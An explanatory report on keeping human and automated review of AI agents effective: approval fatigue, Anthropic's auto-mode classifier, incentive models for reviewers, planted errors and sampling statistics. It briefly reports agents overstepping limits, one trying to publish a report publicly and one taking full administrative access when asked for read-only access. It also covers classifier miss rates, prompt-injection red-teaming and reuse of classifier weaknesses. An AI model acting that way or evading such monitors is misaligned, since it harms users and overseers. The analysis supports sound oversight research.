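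One recommendation for developers is to add deliberate friction at important moments. The interface might ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to say what assumption their approval depends on. It might also offer several courses of action instead of one to accept or reject.

They do not want friction everywhere, because it would only add to reviewers' load. Expert attention is scarce, so an agent should be able to act without asking within clear limits, and software should check whatever needs no judgement. Related actions should reach the reviewer together, as a finished piece of work with all the changes marked.

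Employers would be responsible for enforced breaks, rotation and shifts. Rotation could mean moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, so they keep their skills. A reviewer who missed a planted error might get a break, a different task or retraining. People should not review output if they benefit from approving it, and employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

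Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such output even when it hides problems. They think better explanations alone would not prevent this, because people seldom study explanations closely and may trust the system more just because it provides them.

They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. They concede that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse in performance reviews. They base their case for these measures on earlier research and do not test them.

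### Moving routine approvals to a classifier

Anthropic proposes asking people for approval less often, because permission prompts make developers interrupt other work for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. It would leave routine actions to auto mode's classifier and have people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Some decisions no longer depend on anyone's attention. Auto mode suspends a user's broadest permission rules, which would otherwise let commands bypass the classifier. The classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This resembles the hard stop on the most dangerous drug interactions in hospitals, except that users can get around it.

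Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. These examples show what kind of error the classifier can catch, but not how often it catches them.

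Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want software checks and limits within which an agent can act alone. They differ more over long uninterrupted runs, which Anthropic sees as a benefit. Mitchell and colleagues see a risk that people will be least prepared when their judgement matters most. A developer who has left an agent alone for hours may know little about its work when a high-stakes change comes up for review. No experiment has yet tested whether people judge a high-stakes change better after approving every earlier step or after approving none.

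### Why checking reliable AI becomes expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School approach the problem as one of pay. They call their result the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, it costs more to give people a reason to look for them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the model, which works as follows:

1. The AI makes an error with probability p.
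2. A reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to spend on checking, at a personal cost of c(e). If the output contains an error, the reviewer catches it with probability q(e).
3. The employer cannot see the effort, only whether the final output is correct. That happens with probability 1 − p·(1 − q(e)).
4. The employer therefore pays an amount R for each correct output, and pay cannot fall below zero.
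5. A reviewer who does nothing still earns R whenever the AI is right, with probability 1 − p. Checking raises expected pay by only R·p·q(e), taking q as zero without effort.
6. The reviewer adds effort until the last bit of it costs as much as it earns, which is where R·p·q′(e) = c′(e).
7. To keep effort at the same level, R must therefore rise in proportion to 1/p. If errors become ten times rarer, the payment must become ten times larger.

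Suppose that a proper check takes two minutes, which the reviewer values at $1, and catches 80% of errors, while a reviewer who skips the check catches none. Checking then pays only if R × p × 0.8 is at least $1. Suppose also that each error that gets through costs the employer $10,000:

| AI error rate | Pay needed per correct output | Average loss that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $800 |
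| 1% | $125 | $80 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $8 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a check still prevents $8 of losses for $1 of effort, but an employer who pays by results would have to spend about $1,250 per output to ensure that the reviewer does the check. Nearly all of that money would reward the reviewer for outputs the AI got right. In this example, the employer is better off without checks once the error rate falls below about 1.25%.

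Spot checks of the reviewer's work do not lower the average cost, because an employer who examines one output in ten and pays only for those must pay ten times as much for each. More complicated rules based only on accuracy may do better. For a given number of tasks, Yin and colleagues derive a minimum payment that still grows without limit as the error rate, p, approaches zero, but for a risk-neutral reviewer it grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A fall in the error rate from 10% to 0.1% would triple that minimum.

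According to Knowledge at Wharton, employers may respond to the paradox by delaying the adoption of better AI, accepting its occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In an earlier model by Susan Athey and colleagues, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, giving AI more authority also has the drawback of reducing human effort.

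Bastani and Cachon see more promise in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then check where errors are likely. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some experimental support. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and left the uncertain ones to people, so it offers no protection against confident errors.

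The contracting model leaves out reasons to check other than pay, such as professional pride or concern for a patient. It also assumes that reviewers know how often the AI fails, whereas *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies what happens when workers misjudge its ability. The model fits an employee in front of a message queue better than a developer working on their own project. A developer bears the loss if the agent deletes their files, so they have a reason to check even without a bonus.

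### Paying people to find planted errors

Planted errors offer a way out of the paradox because the employer decides how common they are. Yin and colleagues propose replacing a known share of AI outputs with wrong ones and paying a bonus for each one that the reviewer corrects. They call these outputs sentinel tasks. If ρ is the share of planted errors and b the bonus, a risk-neutral reviewer adds effort until:

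ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

This equation does not include the AI's own error rate. In the example above, if an employer planted errors in 5% of outputs and paid $25 for each correction, the two-minute check would be just worth doing. The bonuses would average $1 per output whether the AI failed once in ten outputs or once in a thousand.

The scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people had corrected, since those look like real ones. They tested the scheme with simulated reviewers who responded to money exactly as the equation predicts. Real reviewers might learn to spot the planted errors, or find the kinds that earn bonuses and overlook others.

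### Evidence for the proposed measures

Researchers have studied the proposed measures to very different degrees:

| Measure | On AI review | In older settings |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Used to measure misses; little tested as a way to reduce them | Routine in airport screening; mixed results in laboratory searches |
| Caps on reviews per person | Simulated only | Indirect evidence from hospitals |
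| Rotation | Apparently untested | Worked on Mackworth's clock |
| Own judgement before the AI's | Tested on AI-assisted decisions, apparently not on agent approvals | Breast-screening readers who judge independently |
| Random sampling | Usable for estimating error rates; apparently untested as a way to improve review | Long established in quality control |

Anthropic's study planted dangerous commands and *Looks Fine to Me* planted silent defects, so both could measure the true rate at which reviewers missed them. Neither study tested whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers attentive over weeks of work.

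**Load caps.** In Turan's simulation, a cap on reviewers' load helps only because Turan assumes that reviewers tire. Results from the New York clinics suggest, but don't prove, that fewer reminders help, and those from the English mammogram readers don't clearly support a cap. A company could find out whether it needs a cap by planting errors at random points in its reviewers' sessions.

**Rotation.** Alternating half-hours on and off watch was effective in Mackworth's clock test, but shorter sessions made little difference to airport screeners' performance. Rotation also means that a reviewer who takes over at an AI agent's thirtieth step has not seen the first 29, a problem Mackworth's watchers did not have.

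**Judgement before the AI's.** In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the design forced them to think first. One version asked for their own decision before showing the AI's. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. For a long drafted reply, forming a judgement first could mean doing most of the work twice. In a refund case, a quicker version would ask the reviewer only for the correct amount before showing the draft.

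### What a clean sample proves

Random sampling means reading a small share of outputs, chosen by chance, to estimate how many are faulty. If a share f of all outputs is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains no fault is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of faults that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a sample of 300 outputs contains no faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is 0.99%. If 1% of outputs were faulty, only about one in 20 such samples would contain no faults. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 1% of outputs are faulty, but at 10,000 outputs a day, up to 99 could still be faulty.

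| Outputs read, none faulty | Plausible share of faulty outputs | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Up to about 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | Up to about 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | Up to about 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

A company can build up the larger samples over several weeks, provided the AI system and its work do not change in the meantime.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every fault in the sample. A tired or hurried auditor misses some, which makes the system look safer than it is. If the auditor misses 30% of faults, the upper limit on the fault rate supported by a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.4%.

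Sampling is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. If a software update caused wrong refund amounts in 5% of replies, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of those replies. But when 10 of 10,000 daily outputs are harmful, a sample of 300 includes none of them on about 74% of days. If only one is harmful, the sample misses it 97% of the time. If reviewers read the sample after the outputs go out, any harmful output they find has already reached someone.

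### Who checks the automatic reviewer?

A classifier that reviews an agent's actions also misses some harmful ones, and somebody has to notice when it fails. Bainbridge raised this problem about automatic alarms in 1983. If a person must watch the classifier as closely as they once watched the agent, the company has not reduced the amount of vigilance required.

Supporters can reply that testing software differs from watching it, because a small team can run thousands of planted attacks through a classifier without waiting for real ones. The classifier's miss rate also need not rise during a session, and it did not in Anthropic's tester study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

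A measured miss rate applies only to the attacks in the test. Auto mode's miss rate has differed between tests and versions, so there is no single figure for everyday use. Each change to the classifier or the agent requires new tests.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack its agents. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4% by the sampling formula. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if the repeats always gave the same result, the limit would be about 4%. The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without auto mode, a rate that would produce fewer than one expected success in 720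 attempts.

A classifier is also more likely than a group of people to make the same mistake every time. If the agents of 1,000 users all attempt the same dangerous action and the classifier consistently mistakes it for a safe one, all 1,000 attempts go through. A thousand people, each with the same 13.6% chance of refusing as Anthropic's testers, would stop about 136 of them, and one refusal could be enough to alert the company. An attacker who finds a weakness in a classifier can also reuse it until someone repairs it, so the company needs a way for users to report what the classifier let through.
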